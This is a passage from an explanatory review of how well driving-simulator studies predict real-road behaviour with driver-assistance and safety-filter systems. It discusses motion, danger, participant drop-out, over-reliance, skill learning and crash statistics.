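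Without the ball, speed, heart rate and breathing were similar in the car and the simulator, although drivers turned the wheel more in the simulator. When the ball appeared, heart rate rose by about five beats per minute in the real car, but the researchers found no such stress reaction in the simulator. Drivers braked 20% more often in the simulator, while in the real car they also steered noticeably more than usual. Simulator data alone would therefore have overestimated how often people brake and underestimated how much they swerve.

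Few validation studies deal with feelings. Czaban notes in a dissertation that most focus on driving performance and neglect physiological and mental stress. Findings on trust are mixed. Hartwich, Witzlack and colleagues (2019) found that trust in highly automated driving did not fall when participants moved from a simulator to a test track.

Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019), in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, studied passengers in real traffic and in a simulator. In the simulator, passengers trusted the automated car less than a car they believed a person was driving. In real traffic, their trust ratings for the two differed less, but they looked at the road and the steering wheel more often when the car drove itself. The simulator therefore exaggerated the difference in trust ratings and understated the difference in how often passengers checked the road and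 the wheel.

### No real danger

Drivers in a simulator know that a crash will not hurt them. In *Portobello* (2024), people took part in the same study in a laboratory and in an on-road simulator, where a researcher drove a real car meant to seem autonomous. About half made similar decisions in both. Many said that deciding whether the car should go or wait weighed on them more on the road. Road tests of this kind can mismeasure trust, since at least one participant may have rated their trust in the researcher at the wheel instead of the automation.

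The lack of danger probably leads drivers to take more risks, which raises the number of crashes with and without assistance. A system that prevents half of those crashes will therefore seem to prevent more per hour than it would on the road. The lack of danger may also raise trust ratings, since drivers risk nothing by trusting a system that cannot hurt anyone, but the result from Hartwich and colleagues does not support this idea. Felt control could be higher or lower than on the road. A driver with nothing to lose by crashing may see a correction only as interference, whereas the same correction on a real road might relieve or frighten them.

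Some researchers use money to give participants a reason to avoid crashing. In the Graz experiment, for example, drivers believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. But losing a few euros is not frightening the way an object rolling in front of a real car is.

Paying participants also changes their behaviour, and the effect depends on what is rewarded. Schwarz and colleagues offered drivers a $15 bonus for a good score in a trivia quiz while the car drove itself. This encouraged them to look at the quiz, so time spent looking away from the road would be a poor measure of trust. A bonus for fast laps would encourage risk, and a penalty for crashes might make people more careful than in everyday driving. Researchers could test whether money is a good substitute for danger by staging the same hazard on a test track and in a simulator. They could run the simulator with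 and without a financial penalty for crashing, then check which condition produces behaviour closer to that on the track.

### Missing motion

Simulators with little or no motion make corrections feel gentler than they are. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (2025), Wei, Becker and colleagues asked 22 professional drivers to rate two steering systems, first in a real car and then in an advanced moving simulator running the same control software. One system steered only near the lane markings, and the other kept the car centred.

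Overall ratings of interaction, safety and performance did not differ significantly between the car and the simulator. But in the simulator, drivers felt that the system acting near the lane markings intervened less strongly and was easier to override. Sideways jerk also tended to feel weaker there, but this difference was not significant. The researchers suspect the cause was the motion platform, which scaled sideways motion down to 75% and filtered out its slowest parts.

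Wei and colleagues treat the ratings that did not differ significantly between the simulator and the road as absolutely valid. Whether that is justified depends on how large a difference the study could have missed, as it does for the claim that a filter does not reduce drivers' agency. With 22 drivers and a 10% significance level, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

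If corrections feel weaker even in a good moving simulator, ratings of comfort and felt control in a fixed simulator are probably too high for any system that steers or brakes. The error is probably largest for the most abrupt system, because the fixed simulator leaves out more of its motion. The racing study may therefore have underestimated how much more comfortable the HCSF is than the LRSF.

Driving is also harder in a simulator that doesn't move, because people cannot feel that they are cornering too fast. Unassisted drivers then make more mistakes, so a safety filter has more to prevent. Wen and colleagues add that drivers in their fixed simulator probably felt less urgency when the car ahead slowed.

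Simulator motion matters more in some experiments than in others. Schwarz and colleagues describe studies of adaptive cruise control from the 1990s that gave similar results with and without motion. They consider motion critical for drivers who are not watching the road, since feeling the car slow down may be the first sign that something has changed.

### Who takes part and who drops out

Most participants in the main experiments, including those in Delft and Tokyo, were young or came from universities. They probably react faster than the average driver and are more used to gaming wheels, so they need fewer corrections and find the system less intrusive than someone who triggers it often would. An experiment with young drivers may therefore underestimate how many crashes the system would prevent for older ones. Volunteers interested in new technology may also give higher trust ratings.

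Simulator sickness narrows the sample further. *Enhancing Driving Ability in Older Adults through Health Exercises and Physical Activity* cites research in which older people, women and people with a history of motion sickness were more likely to get it. The problem is common even in good equipment. One validation criterion for the moving simulator used in *Lane departure on combined curves* allowed up to a quarter of participants to feel sick. In the driving-style experiment by Haselberger and colleagues, ten of 42 people had to stop.

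Drop-out makes comfort ratings too high because the people who felt worst are missing. It can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose 30 people drive with a jerky filter, and six of them feel sick and leave before the questionnaire. The other 24 rate their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average, and the six would have rated theirs at 2. The published average is 4.0 instead of 3.6. A gentle filter that made nobody sick and scored 3.8 would then look worse than the jerky one, although it is more comfortable. Researchers should therefore report how many people dropped out of each group and when.

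### Minutes instead of months

People in the racing study drove with a filter for ten minutes. An owner who drives half an hour a day drives for 90 hours in six months, or 540 times as long. In that time, an owner can stop noticing corrections that felt strange at first, or become annoyed enough to switch the system off. Ratings of felt control and comfort from a first drive may therefore be too low or too high.

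The direction of the bias is clearer for over-reliance, which is depending on a system more than its reliability justifies. The driver first has to learn that the system usually works, then start watching the road less or braking later, and then encounter a situation the system cannot handle. If a system fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure during a ten-minute drive is about one in 6,000. Researchers can stage a failure, but after ten minutes most drivers will still be wary of the system. Short experiments therefore tend to underestimate over-reliance and make imperfect systems look safer than they are.

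Even so, some experiments have found signs of it within one session. Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020), in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, had 48 people drive through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking. The system missed hazards for some drivers, gave false alarms for others and worked perfectly for the rest. Later in the drive, it failed to respond to a potentially fatal hazard. The researchers called the cars Level 3, although drivers had to watch for failures, which J3016 makes the driver's job at Level 2.

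Drivers whose braking system was less sensitive had stayed more vigilant and handled this failure better, and none of them crashed. Drivers did worse when the car was more automated, with every kind of braking.

This fits an older theory. Mahr (2010) explains that people rely on a system less and check the situation for themselves when it misses more hazards, but respond to its alerts more slowly or ignore it when it gives false alarms.

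The experiment does not show that a less sensitive system is safer overall. It mainly tested how drivers cope with a failure, and a less sensitive system fails more often. Suppose drivers meet 1,000 hazards with each of two systems:

| System | Hazards missed | Share of misses that the driver also fails to handle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| More sensitive | 10 | 30% | 3 |

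Drivers with the more sensitive system are 30 times as likely to crash when it fails, but they still have fewer crashes overall. No one crashed with the less sensitive system, but if a third of the participants used it, that is only 16 people, and the result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% per person. Wen and colleagues doubt that designers should deliberately give up control to keep drivers engaged, because this could reduce safety and increase workload.

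Watching the road does not always prevent a crash. In *Automation expectation mismatch* (2018), a test-track study by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, some drivers who were supervising automation hit an obstacle while looking at it. As the title suggests, the problem was what they expected, because a driver can see an obstacle and still assume that the car will deal with it. Researchers who measure attention only by where people look would classify these drivers as attentive until they crashed.

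### Taking the assistance away

Researchers can look for after-effects by letting people use a system and then removing it, but they also need a comparison group that practised without assistance. Suppose both groups start with lap times of 200 seconds. After practice, the unassisted group takes 180 seconds, and the assisted group takes 190 with the system removed. The assisted drivers have improved, but they have learned less than they would have without assistance.

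Oh and colleagues recorded slower laps after they removed the filters. This fits the pattern, because the unassisted group kept improving and ended slightly faster than both filter groups, but none of these differences was significant.

Lap time was also an imprecise measure, because the researchers used only each person's final lap. Laps took about three minutes, so most people could finish only one full lap in the five-minute third session, and a single spin could determine their result. Lap time is also only an indirect measure of over-reliance on a safety filter. Checking whether drivers still brake too late after the filter is removed would be more direct.

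Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested learning more thoroughly in *Cyber Racing Coach*. Their 48 participants, recruited from the University of Michigan, steered a simulated racing car while the computer controlled its speed. Each did eight runs without help, then 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more without help.

One group trained without steering assistance, a second had full assistance in every training run, and a third started with full assistance that faded to nothing, faster for those who drove well. A score from 0 to 100 combined lap time, departures from the track and how much of the lap the driver completed.

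| Training | Average score before | Average score after | Average lap time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5 | 68.0 | 112.2 s |
| Full assistance | 39.2 | 63.4 | 111.9 s |
| Fading assistance | 49.6 | 86.8 | 108.8 s |

Drivers who trained with full assistance scored about 95 by the end of training, but only 63 when they then drove without it. They would have seemed the best drivers of the three groups from their training runs alone. The group whose assistance was gradually reduced scored significantly higher than both other groups after training and completed every lap.

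Shen and colleagues conclude that constant full assistance gives no benefit over self-teaching. The two groups improved by about the same amount, but with only 16 people in each, the confidence interval for the difference in their final scores extends about 16 points either way, so full assistance could have been somewhat better or considerably worse.

At full strength, the system also cancelled the driver's own force on the wheel, so these participants were holding a wheel that turned by itself. That is closer to being driven than to sharing control. A safety filter that acts only near the limit leaves the driver much more to practise, so the result does not show that such a filter would hinder learning.

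The fading group's advantage may have come partly from advice, because the researchers told its members how to handle the wheel at each stage of assistance. They had also driven without assistance in their last two training runs, as they would in the final test. The full-assistance group went straight from a self-turning wheel to an ordinary one, and Shen and colleagues attribute some of its wide turns to confusion over the change. If the problem was only unfamiliarity, scores should have recovered over the eight final runs, whereas a gap in skill would have lasted longer. A repeat test weeks later would be better still, because ten minutes is a short time over which to measure what people remember.

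### Crashes on real roads

Simulator experiments cannot show whether assistance prevents crashes in everyday use, and the evidence from the road is not encouraging for partial automation (Level 2). An undated article on the car website The Autopian quotes Jessica Cicchino, head of research at IIHS, as saying there is "no clear evidence that partial automation is preventing crashes". Cicchino adds that users and regulators should not mistake partial automation for a safety feature. According to the article, lane departure prevention systems may not reduce crashes either.

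A fall in a substitute measure, such as lane departures, may not mean an equal fall in crashes. In the truck study, lane-keeping assistance cut distracted drivers' lane departures by about two thirds, but most departures on an empty test track would not have led to a crash. On the road, owners may also switch the system off or pay less attention because they have it.

The Autopian is more positive about automatic emergency braking, which it links to small but measurable reductions in collision insurance claims. Like a safety filter, emergency braking leaves the driving to the person until danger is close, so the driver has less opportunity to rely on the system to watch the road. Partial automation takes over routine driving, which may be why its benefits are harder to find, though the difference could also arise because the two kinds of system deal with different crashes.

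Partial automation may have an effect even when a study finds "no clear evidence" of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in crashes, researchers would need about 6,100 crashes among cars without the system and the same amount of driving with it. The emergency that Nkusi and colleagues staged produced three collisions in about 94 hours of simulated driving. At that rate, a simulator experiment would need about 190,000 hours of driving per group.

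Insurance and police records contain enough crashes, but owners were not randomly assigned their cars. Cars with partial automation may be newer, and their owners may drive more on motorways, where crashes are rarer per kilometre. Researchers also need to know whether the system was on at the time of each crash. Otherwise they measure the effect of owning the system, which includes driving done with it switched off.
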